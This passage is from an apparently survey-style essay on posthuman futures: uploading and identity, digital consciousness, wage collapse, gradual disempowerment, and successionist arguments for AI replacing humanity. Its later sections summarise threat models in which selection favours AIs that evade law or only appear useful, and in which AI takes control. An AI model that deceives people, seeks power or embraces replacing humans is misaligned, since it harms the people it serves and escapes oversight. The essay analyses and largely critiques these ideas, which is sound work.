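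AI could speed up the human routes, but Schons doubts that it would shorten them as much as people expect, because tissue takes time to preserve, stain and photograph no matter how intelligent the planner is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reaches a similar conclusion for a world that already has superintelligent AI. It estimates that a first human emulation would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year, because researchers would need to study how neurons change and test the whole process on mice before scanning a human brain. These are rough guesses about technology that nobody has built, but the steps would be hard to reorder.

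Human routes to superintelligence could succeed before AI does if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped it for several decades. Emulation would have the best chance in that time, since embryo selection would have only one or two generations to work. Without such a delay, humans would most likely become superintelligent only with the help of an ASI. People who hope an ASI will transform them would first have to live alongside it as ordinary humans, probably for a year or more.

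## If humans became posthuman, would humanity have died out?

Suppose one of these methods works and kills nobody, and a few centuries later the only intelligent beings on Earth are posthumans who descend from us or carry our memories. Whether humanity has died out depends on what happened to the species, whether the people who changed survived the change, and whether their successors experience anything.

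### When one species turns into another

Biologists count some species as extinct even though their descendants live on. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several ways for species to begin and end. In budding, a new species branches off and the old one survives. In bifurcation, the old species splits into two new ones and counts as extinct. In anagenesis, a whole lineage changes so much that biologists give it a new name, and the old species again counts as extinct. A species can also die out with no descendants, as the dodo did.

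Researchers who work from fossils count every disappearance, so the extinction rate they measure is

μ* = λβ + λₐ + μ

Here λ is the rate at which lineages branch, β is the share of branchings that are bifurcations, λₐ is the rate of anagenesis, and μ is the rate at which lineages end without descendants. Researchers who work from the family trees of living species measure only μ. If λ were 0.2 per million years, β 0.25, λₐ 0.05 and μ 0.1, the extinction rate measured from fossils would be 0.2, and half of the species recorded as extinct would have left descendants. Silvestro and colleagues examined nine groups of organisms and found that fossils and family trees agreed for only three under a standard model, but for eight once they allowed for the different kinds of speciation. *Forty years later*, a review of the five largest mass extinctions, also describes the fossil record as probably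 full of "pseudo-extinction", in which a lineage carried on under another name.

Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, explains how people could do this to themselves. Most definitions of a species involve shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Heritable gene editing could alter the human genome over many generations, perhaps with genes from other animals. The two groups would separate once enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have viable children together. Nobody would have to intend this, since parents who only wanted healthier children could each make a small change, and the changes would accumulate. (Rueda also considers whether humans have a duty to do it deliberately, and concludes that they don't.)

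If some families refused to become posthuman, the posthumans would branch off as a new species (budding), and *Homo sapiens* would last as long as those families' descendants did. If everyone took part, the whole species would gradually change into another (anagenesis), and there would be no last human. Each generation could have children with the one before, even if the 500th could not have children with the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains that the boundaries between species are nearly always vague. Biologists also have more than twenty definitions of "species".

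Whatever the definition, evolutionary biologists don't expect to find a trait that all humans and only humans have. On the standard view, an organism is human because it belongs to the human lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a family, where looking exactly like one of the sons doesn't make a boy a member. So a robot indistinguishable from a person would not be *Homo sapiens*, but a girl whose edited genes let her live for 400 years would be, unless her lineage had already become a new species. Uploads are not organisms, so if everyone uploaded, the species would end with the last biological human.

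### What "humanity" means

Unless "humanity" just means the species, its survival depends on more than the species surviving. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes futures in which the species survives but humanity seems to be over. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In another, the few survivors of a catastrophe can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. In a third, every human life is wretched.

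Cases like these suggest that humanity is a moral kind, made up of beings who can reason, respond to moral arguments and live well. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view, writing that if we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them. Posthumans would then be part of humanity, and so would an ASI that was a moral agent, even though it had no human ancestors.

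Humanity might also be a continuing community. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines separate generations of humans, each starting from scratch and unaware of any before it. The species survives, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If he is right, posthumans would continue the community by reading our books, tending our graves and carrying on our arguments, but not if they deleted our records, however wise or happy they were.

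Finneron-Burns prefers a stricter definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity ends if uploads or AI replace us, even if they can do everything we can. She defends requiring human bodies with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams: from the point of view of the cosmos, it makes no difference which species makes scientific discoveries, but it may matter to us that humans make them.

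That gives humans a reason to care about their own kind, but it is a weaker test of whether humanity has ended. Posthumans might feel the same kinship with their human grandparents, and regard themselves as the same people at a later stage. Requiring human bodies also works better for uploads than for gene editing, because no one could say in which generation the edited bodies stopped being human. The community view accounts better for gradual change. The English of today could not hold a conversation with the English of the year 1000, yet nobody thinks the English died out in between.

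### Would the people who uploaded survive?

A community could continue even if every member died in the transition to posthumanity. Embryo selection and heritable editing mostly avoid the danger of killing existing people, because they shape people who have not yet been born. Uploading is meant to change people who already exist, so they have to survive the process.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three procedures for uploading a mind, none of which is yet possible. Destructive uploading destroys the brain to scan it. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading copies a living brain and leaves it intact.

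Chalmers's argument against survival starts with nondestructive uploading. A clinic scans a man called Dave and sends him home unharmed (BioDave), while a copy wakes up in a computer (DigiDave). BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, and the natural explanation is that he is Dave and DigiDave is someone else. If the scan instead destroys the brain, DigiDave is just as he was in the first case, so it's hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

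The argument for survival starts with gradual uploading. Suppose a clinic replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later month seems any different. If he is the same person after each month as he was before it, then the fully electronic Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original. Anyone who denies this must accept that replacing 1% of a brain, or a single neuron if the steps were smaller, can kill someone. The clinic could then speed up the replacement to take hours, minutes or seconds. The limit of this process is replacing the entire brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

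The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one is wrong. Theories of personal identity disagree about which.

| Theory | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | Copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Dave survives | Dave survives | both have a claim to be Dave |
| Biological | Dave dies at some unclear point | Dave dies | only the original is Dave |
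| Closest continuer | Dave survives | Dave survives | only the original is Dave |
| Parfit | what matters survives | what matters survives | what matters survives in both |

On psychological theories, a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in the right way. Biological theories require a living brain or body. On closest-continuer theories, Dave is whichever later being has the closest connection to him, so, oddly, whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to a brain somewhere else.

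Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped much of this debate, thought that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined a patient whose two brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the patient, because they are not identical to each other. Yet each has the relation to the patient that makes ordinary survival worth wanting. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* reaches a similar position by distinguishing a type, such as a novel, from a token, such as one printed copy of it. Uploading destroys the token but saves the type, and he argues that this may be worthwhile.

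Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards the same view of destructive uploading but would hesitate to undergo it. The philosopher Susan Schneider is more pessimistic. She points out that people normally follow a continuous path through space, whereas an uploaded mind would have to leave the skull as data and reappear in a computer, possibly on another continent. She thinks gradual replacement has the same problems as a sudden scan.

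Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, argues that an upload might have no mind, in which case uploading is suicide. By the time uploading is possible, medicine may offer long and healthy lives to people who stay biological, so they would have little to gain by taking the risk. That depends on how much uploading offers. If staying biological gave someone another 500 years, and uploading gave them a 50% chance of 10,000, uploading would give them ten times as many years on average. A cautious person might still refuse. The gamble is much worse for humanity as a whole than it looks for one person, because everyone would be relying on the same theory that uploads have minds. If everyone uploaded, a 50% risk that the theory was wrong would be a 50% chance that everyone died.

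Philosophers are divided on what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professionals, in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. In the 2020 edition of the survey, about 54% considered uploading to be death and 27% considered it survival.

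Uploading people would not settle whether they survive the process. Every upload would remember going into the clinic and waking up afterwards, and would sincerely report that nobody had died, whether or not it was the same person. If the pessimists are right, universal destructive uploading would kill eight billion people, making it the largest mass killing in history rather than the harmless way of Going Extinct, in Torres's sense, that it appeared to be.

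### Would digital successors be conscious?

Uploads might also not be conscious. Torres describes a world exactly like ours, with people writing poetry and supporting their favourite sports teams, except that none of them has any experiences. Philosophers call such beings zombies. If consciousness is what matters, a digital civilisation of zombies would amount to normative extinction.

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whether those parts are cells or circuits. Chalmers supports this by imagining a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones that respond to inputs exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour would never change, and she would go on describing her experiences as before. If she ended up with no consciousness, it must have vanished suddenly or faded away. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single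 neuron, or even part of one, eliminated a rich inner life. Fading would mean that at some stage she saw the world in black and white while sincerely insisting that the sunset was red. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that she would stay fully conscious throughout.

He adds that some properties carry over into a simulation and others don't. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect.

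On the biological view, simulating a brain does not by itself produce consciousness. John Searle, the view's best-known defender, compared thinking to digestion, since even a perfect computer model of a stomach will never digest a pizza. He also imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man's answers are fluent, but he understands none of them, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer running a program. Some neuroscientists connect consciousness with the work of keeping a body alive, which a computer does not have to do. Supporters of integrated information theory think that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so the same program could be conscious on one machine and not on another.

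The fading argument is good but not conclusive. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, and some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Functionalists can reply that these patients have damaged judgement, whereas the half-replaced patient reasons perfectly well. The argument also assumes that a computer can imitate everything relevant that a neuron does, which Chalmers acknowledges may be false. But biological theorists can't say what circuits would lack, because nobody knows how neurons produce experience.

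Even if the functionalist argument succeeds, it would cover only systems organised like a brain. An AI built from scratch is not a copy of any brain, so showing that it is conscious would take a separate argument. The same is true of an upload that engineers had redesigned to make it superintelligent. The functionalist case is therefore strongest for the digital successors most like us, which are the least likely to be superintelligent.

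No instrument can detect consciousness, either. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting that electronic brains can be conscious once they have friends with partly electronic brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people would come to believe, but the friends would behave normally whichever theory was true. If everyone uploaded and the biological theorists were right, no conscious people would be left to discover the mistake.

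### Posthumans too strange to judge

Some posthumans might be conscious and still so unlike us that we couldn't tell whether their existence was a good outcome. David Roden develops this idea in his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*. He uses "Wide Humanity" to mean the network of people, institutions and technology that depends on biological humans. A phone is part of this network because nobody would use or maintain it without us. According to his disconnection thesis, a descendant of the network becomes posthuman when technological change lets it act independently of the network. It need not be more intelligent than a human, so his use of "posthuman" differs from Bostrom's.

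Disconnection could happen in many ways, and Roden thinks we can infer almost nothing from it about what the resulting beings would be like. They might not have selves or languages that we could recognise. We would therefore have to make such beings, or become them, to judge the worth of their lives.

This is a problem for anyone who wants posthumans to exist because their lives would be better than ours. Rueda uses Bostrom's comparison between humans and chimpanzees to argue against transhumanists that people who can't imagine a posthuman life have no basis for promising that it will be wonderful. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who writes that "posthumans may mostly value things we are unable to care about". Agar makes the related point that experiences that members of one species properly value may have no value for another.

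Bostrom replies that we already value intelligence, health and emotional control, so our present values give us reason to want much more of them. This is convincing for posthumans who are still much like us, such as people who stay healthy for 200 years, but less convincing for stranger kinds. If chimpanzees had had a say in their own evolution, they might have approved of bigger brains as a way to find more fruit, without foreseeing that some of their descendants would choose to fast for religious reasons.

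If posthumans would exist in addition to us, Roden's view also undermines the case against them, since we can't know that their lives would be bad. But if they would replace us, people would be giving up lives they know to be worth living for something they can't assess, and they couldn't reverse the decision.

The table applies this to the three types of extinction. A biologist could fill in the first two columns by observation, except where the boundary between species is vague. The other two columns depend on theories that nobody knows how to test.

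| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative, if consciousness is what matters | Do the people who change survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All families edit their children's genes until their descendants are a new species | yes, as fossil researchers count | no | no | yes, for a normal lifetime or longer |
| Some families do this and the others continue unchanged | no | no | no | yes, for a normal lifetime or longer |
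| Everyone replaces brain and body bit by bit, and functionalists are right | yes | no | no | probably |
| The same, but biological theorists are right | yes | no | yes | no |
| Everyone undergoes a destructive scan, and the uploads are conscious | yes | no | no | disputed |
| Everyone makes a conscious copy, and the originals later die childless | yes | no | no | the originals die naturally, but Parfit would say that what matters continues |
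| Beings of Roden's kind replace everyone | yes | no | unknown | depends on the method |

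## Would ordinary humans survive alongside posthumans?

Some people would refuse to become posthuman even if the change were safe and free. They and their descendants would share the world with far more capable beings. Even if those beings wished them no harm, ordinary humans might die out because they could no longer afford food or land.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, contrasts two views of what should happen to them. On the coexistence view, posthumans should exist and ordinary humans should live on beside them. On the replacement view, posthumans should take the place of ordinary humans. Torres thinks that a world which aimed for coexistence would end in replacement anyway:

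1. Posthumans would run the world.
2. Ordinary humans would be useless to them.
3. Humans would go on using finite resources that posthumans could put to other uses.
4. Humans would therefore not last more than "a brief moment".

This conclusion also assumes that posthumans would have no other reason to leave humans alone and that nothing would stop them from taking what humans use. Fondness could be one such reason, since people spend money on useless things they are fond of, such as old pets. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres mentions that posthumans might keep "legacy humans" in pens or as pets, but thinks humans would more likely disappear.

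### Power and resources

Torres expects superintelligent machines to take control for the same reason that humans dominate the planet and chimpanzees don't. This is plausible for superintelligences but not for every posthuman. People who lived for 400 years with ordinary minds might be no more powerful than other rich people. An aligned ASI might also obey humans, though not all hopeful plans involve this. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes a scenario called AI 2040 in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy ASIs, which then create a utopia for them. Humans would survive in that scenario but would no longer run the world.

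How much humans would be in the way depends on where the posthumans live. Farms and pasture cover about a third of the Earth's land, and posthumans who lived only on Earth might want much of it for solar panels and data centres. But many transhumanists imagine posthumans building a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of that light. The same share of a $100,000 income is less than a hundredth of a cent. Leaving the Earth intact would mean giving up a much larger share of the available building material, since it contains about half the mass of the four inner planets.

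Humans would be most at risk from competition for resources after posthumans had taken over the economy but before they had expanded into space.

### Wages that don't cover food

Humans might still be useful to posthumans, because both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI with a robot body can write 1,000 pages of software or tend ten gardens in a day, while Maria can write one page or tend one garden. The AI gives up 100 pages for each garden it tends and Maria gives up only one, so she has a comparative advantage in gardening. The AI's owner would gain by hiring her at any price below 100 pages a garden, so she could earn nearly 100 times as much as she would by writing software.

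But Maria has to eat. Suppose the plot of land that feeds her could instead hold enough solar panels to run another AI. That AI would write 1,000 pages a day. Its hardware and upkeep would cost the equivalent of 200 pages, leaving its owner up to 800 for rent. A farmer would have to match that rent, so a day's food for Maria would cost at least 800 pages. Her wage would buy less than an eighth of it, so she would starve even though both sides gain from her job.

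If anything, the example understates the price of food. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm on that land would average roughly 20 kilowatts, enough to run nearly 30 AIs at the earlier figure of about 700 watts to match a brain.

Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar conclusion with a standard model of the economy:

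Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AIs), K is capital such as factories, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by m⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a millionfold increase in labour and capital would cut wages to about a quarter of their old level, and technology would have to become about four times as productive to make up for it.

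Innovation might well keep wages up at first, because AGIs would also do research, and Barnett thinks this could last for many years. He expects wages to fall eventually because innovation has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because people starve and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. AGIs would remove this floor if they could work for less than a person's food costs.

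In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. In making these guesses, he allowed for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

Horses are the usual precedent for workers being replaced by machines. *What about the horses*, by a writer who had argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, addresses the objection that horses' numbers collapsed even though they too must have had some comparative advantage over engines. A reader's comment adds that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. *Learning more from horse employment history* offers a slightly more hopeful toy model, in which people can stay employed at a living wage indefinitely, but only if technology that makes humans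 more productive advances fast enough relative to full automation.

None of this would matter to Maria if she owned the plot, because she could eat what she grew, or collect the rent and buy food with it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests that people may need income other than wages. Whether they get it depends partly on governments.

### Gradual disempowerment

Governments now have practical reasons to care whether people can eat. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove those reasons without any AI plotting to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.

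In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies sell coffee because people like it and earn the money to buy it. If AI did the work, most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The change could begin before AI was good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has little reason to study it, which leaves employers with fewer accountants and more need for AI.

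States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government has to be careful how it treats a crowd if its soldiers might refuse to fire, and an automated army would remove that constraint. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that killed its followers used to lose the people who spread it, but AIs could keep spreading one that was deadly to humans.

These systems might not correct one another. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Countries that limited AI to protect their citizens might also fall behind countries that didn't.

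Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. They quote a personal estimate from 2024 by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. If so, he thought the last survivors would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

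*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might stop if hundreds of millions of people lost their jobs while they could still vote, strike and riot. But those people would have the most power to stop the process early on, when it had done them the least harm.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. These states are better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would starve, since the Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. However, their rulers still need loyal officials and soldiers, whereas a fully automated state might not need anyone.

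### Selection among digital minds

Posthumans who wanted to keep humans alive might not stay in charge. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AIs will meet all three conditions, because companies will use many different AIs, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever work best.

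Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its AI not to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it.

Almost any competing products would meet the three conditions for selection, and Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Meeting them means that selection will happen, but doesn't determine which traits it will favour. While humans are the customers, an AI spreads by being useful to them, much as dogs spread by being good company. Hendrycks notes that an AI could also spread by only appearing useful. The pressure to please people would weaken further if AIs did most of their business with one another.

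Bostrom described a bleaker possibility in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. Uploads could copy themselves in moments, so those that spent all their time working and copying might crowd out those that spent some of it on friendship, jokes or music. Competition might even eliminate consciousness, if unconscious programs could do the same work more efficiently. If uploads with ordinary human pleasures couldn't survive the competition, biological humans would be even less likely to.

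How fast selection worked would depend on how much protecting humans reduced the number of copies a digital mind left. The table is for a fixed number of digital minds, 99% of which protect humans at first. The protectors leave slightly fewer copies in each generation than the others do, and the table shows how long it would take for their share to fall to 1%.

| Disadvantage per generation | Generations needed | If a generation lasts 25 years | If a generation lasts a week |
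|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 914 | 23,000 years | 18 years |
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 2.3 million years | 1,800 years |
| 1 part in 2.2 billion | 20 billion | 500 billion years | 390 million years |

The last row assumes that protecting humans means giving up only the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Selection against such a small sacrifice would be extremely weak, even among minds that changed every week. But concern for humans might come with habits that cause a larger disadvantage, such as refusing to lie to them or break their laws. If that disadvantage were 1%, the minds that protect humans could nearly disappear within 18 years. They might also stop caring about humans for reasons unrelated to any disadvantage.

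A single decision-making body at the top of the world order, which Bostrom calls a "singleton", could stop this selection. It might be a democratic world government or an ASI. It could tax the most ruthless minds, limit copying, or reserve land for humans, and nobody could avoid these rules by moving to a rival jurisdiction. Hendrycks also thinks that unprecedented global coordination could stop natural selection. But a singleton that didn't care about humans would be worse for them than competition, because they would have no other power to turn to.

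### Would property, law or affection protect humans?

Humans could live without wages if they owned enough land or shares. Even a tiny stake might feed a family if the economy grew a thousandfold and food prices didn't rise as fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital is enough to keep power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats didn't starve, so his example gives more reason to fear losing influence than going extinct.

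The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raise the more serious worry that humans might become too weak to defend their property. Most people also own too little to live on, so they would need government payments. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep serving people if it no longer depended on them.

Law might protect humans if posthumans emerged gradually within existing institutions. Posthumans would want courts to enforce their own contracts, and might fear that taking humans' property would set a precedent for taking theirs. This fear would deter them only if they couldn't draw a clear line between humans and themselves. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while taking the land of Indigenous peoples. Enhanced people with unenhanced parents would find it harder to draw such a line than AIs with no human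 relatives would.

Family ties might also give posthumans a reason to care about humans. An upload who remembered growing up with a sister would probably not let her starve. But the sister would eventually die, and uploads created centuries later might know humans only as a distant ancestral species. People today care about chimpanzees and protect some in reserves, but chimpanzee numbers in the wild have fallen as people have cleared forests and hunted them. Posthumans who cared about us to the same degree might keep a few thousand humans and take the rest of the land.

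### Losing power and dying out

Disempowerment would make extinction easier, but humans could be disempowered without going extinct. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art and have stronger ties between tribes than before, but remain marginal within modern states. Horses lost most of their work to engines, and there are far fewer of them now, but people still keep them for pleasure.

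Even well-fed people might die out by having too few children. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to offer romantic partners and engaging virtual worlds. If these led every couple to have only one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to one in 33 generations, or about 800 years. But some groups, such as the Amish, have large families and avoid much modern technology. Their share of the population would grow, so low birth rates are more likely to shrink humanity than to end it.

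Torres's "brief moment" therefore seems too pessimistic if posthumans care about humans even slightly, or if law restrains them until they move into space. But even a small yearly risk adds up over very long periods. If posthumans' protection had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and humans died out when it failed, humans would have a 90% chance of surviving for a century, a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Humans could survive indefinitely only if the risk kept falling, perhaps because they had settled in many places or because posthumans had made the protection very hard to repeal. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humans would have about an 82% chance of never dying out in this way.

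## Could people choose to be replaced?

Humanity might also end because some people want AI to take its place. Successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should let it take over, even if humans die out. Low wages or competition for land could end humanity without anyone intending it, but successionists would willingly accept that outcome, and some think it would be wrong to prevent it.

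### Who wants AI to take over?

Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that thinking machines would take humanity's place, welcomed the prospect. He writes that human genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will replace us, which he calls "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for success), considers the succession inevitable. He accepts that AIs may "displace us from existence" and thinks people should not resist. These quotations come from a Truthdig article by Torres, who strongly opposes both men's views.

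The best-known account of Larry Page's views is also second-hand. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalls the Google co-founder arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal essay, dates the conversation to 2017. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives 2015 as the year Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species.

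The Vox article, by Sigal Samuel, describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. The symposium's host, the market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, why not let it? Samuel also discusses effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

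Musk's position is less clear. In 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Among the reactions Torres collected, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treated the post as a new version of Musk's old warning and noted that he was still concerned about AI safety.

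Musk doesn't say in the post what happens to humans afterwards, and the metaphor doesn't settle the question, since computers keep their boot loaders and run them again at every start. According to Shapira's *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover*, Musk had said in a podcast interview earlier in 2026 that people could not expect to stay in charge for long, because they would soon have only 1% of the combined intelligence of humans and AI. He also claimed to have a plan, which Shapira considers flimsy, for AI that would support human flourishing. Musk seems to expect humans to lose control, but this is poor evidence that he wants them gone.

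### The argument for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller defended replacement in a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. People will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including traits that would give these beings much better lives than ours.
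3. The planet's resources could support more of these beings if humans were not using them.
4. People therefore have a strong reason to bring their own species to an end and leave the planet to artificial successors.

People could be replaced without anyone being killed if they stopped having children. Many people already accept the first premise, for example when they pay to store nuclear waste safely for the sake of people who will live thousands of years from now. In support of the second premise, about 280 million people suffer from depression and 55 million have dementia, and designers could leave such conditions out of AIs. The argument is stronger if AIs need less room than humans. On the earlier figures, the cropland that feeds one person could power nearly 30 AIs, so replacement could greatly increase the number of good lives even if AIs lived no better than humans.

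Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, rejects successionism, though he used to believe it and still finds the arguments compelling. He points out that nothing physically special about humans guarantees they will always be superior to machines. That supports the claim that AI could be more capable than people, but Shiller's argument depends on AIs having better lives. Greater capability doesn't ensure a better life, since a chess program that beats everyone gets no pleasure from winning.

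People might also come to want such successors without any philosophical argument. In a comment on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader imagines someone who finds a future version of Claude so compassionate and wise that he makes it his descendant instead of having children.

### Objections to replacement

Shiller's argument is weakest where it assumes that humans would be in the way. If artificial beings could live in space, humans could keep the whole planet and their successors would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Someone who wanted as much happiness as possible would still want to give the Earth to AIs, since it could hold hundreds of billions of them. But then humans would give up everything they have for a tiny proportional gain.

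The successors might also feel nothing. Suppose that 30 AIs could replace each person, and that each would live as well as a human if it were conscious. Replacement would then increase expected happiness if the chance that the AIs were conscious was above about 3%. At 4%, it would do so despite a 96% chance of leaving a world without any experience in it. Most people would refuse that gamble. Since nobody could undo the replacement, they would also have reason to wait for a better understanding of consciousness.

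Consciousness might not be enough, either. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, because millions of copies of one system might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He also wants them to care about art and philosophy. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics helps with nearly every goal, but it might have no interest in music.

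Another objection concerns the rights of people alive now. The last generation might suffer badly even if nobody were killed. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that humanity was about to end. A cancer researcher might see little reason to start a project that would take 50 years. The harm to living people might therefore be greater than Shiller's first premise allows, since it requires that harm to be small.

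Many people would also refuse. If 1% of the world's population went on having children, and their numbers doubled every 25 years, there would be eight billion people again in about 170 years. Replacement by choice alone would need almost everyone to agree, and the descendants of those who refused would later have to agree too. Anyone determined to complete it would probably have to use force at some point, and the replacement would then no longer be voluntary.

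Some people want the future to belong to their descendants. *why i am not a successionist* favors a future in which human descendants spread to other planets, even if this happens more slowly and produces less total well-being than replacement by AI. This preference need not be speciesist, though Page would presumably call it that. Parents who would not exchange their daughter for a happier child are not claiming that other children matter less. Attachment of this kind can justify keeping humanity going, but it wouldn't justify mistreating conscious AIs that already existed.

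### Three views of why extinction is bad

How we judge replacement depends heavily on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the condition of Being Extinct, and sorts the possible answers into three positions.

On *equivalence views*, human extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct causes suffering or early death. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children. On his view, people have no reason to create happy successors, because beings who never exist don't miss anything. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

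*Further-loss views* add that Being Extinct is bad because of what the world would lose. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, since only the death of everyone removes the whole human future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Whether successors could make up for the loss depends on what is lost. Conscious AIs could be happy and finish the work of science, but they could not replace human families or friendships, which Scheffler includes among the things that would disappear with us.

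*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Like most pro-extinctionists, he opposes killing people and wants humanity to die out by having no children. Others, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, want humans to die out for the sake of other species.

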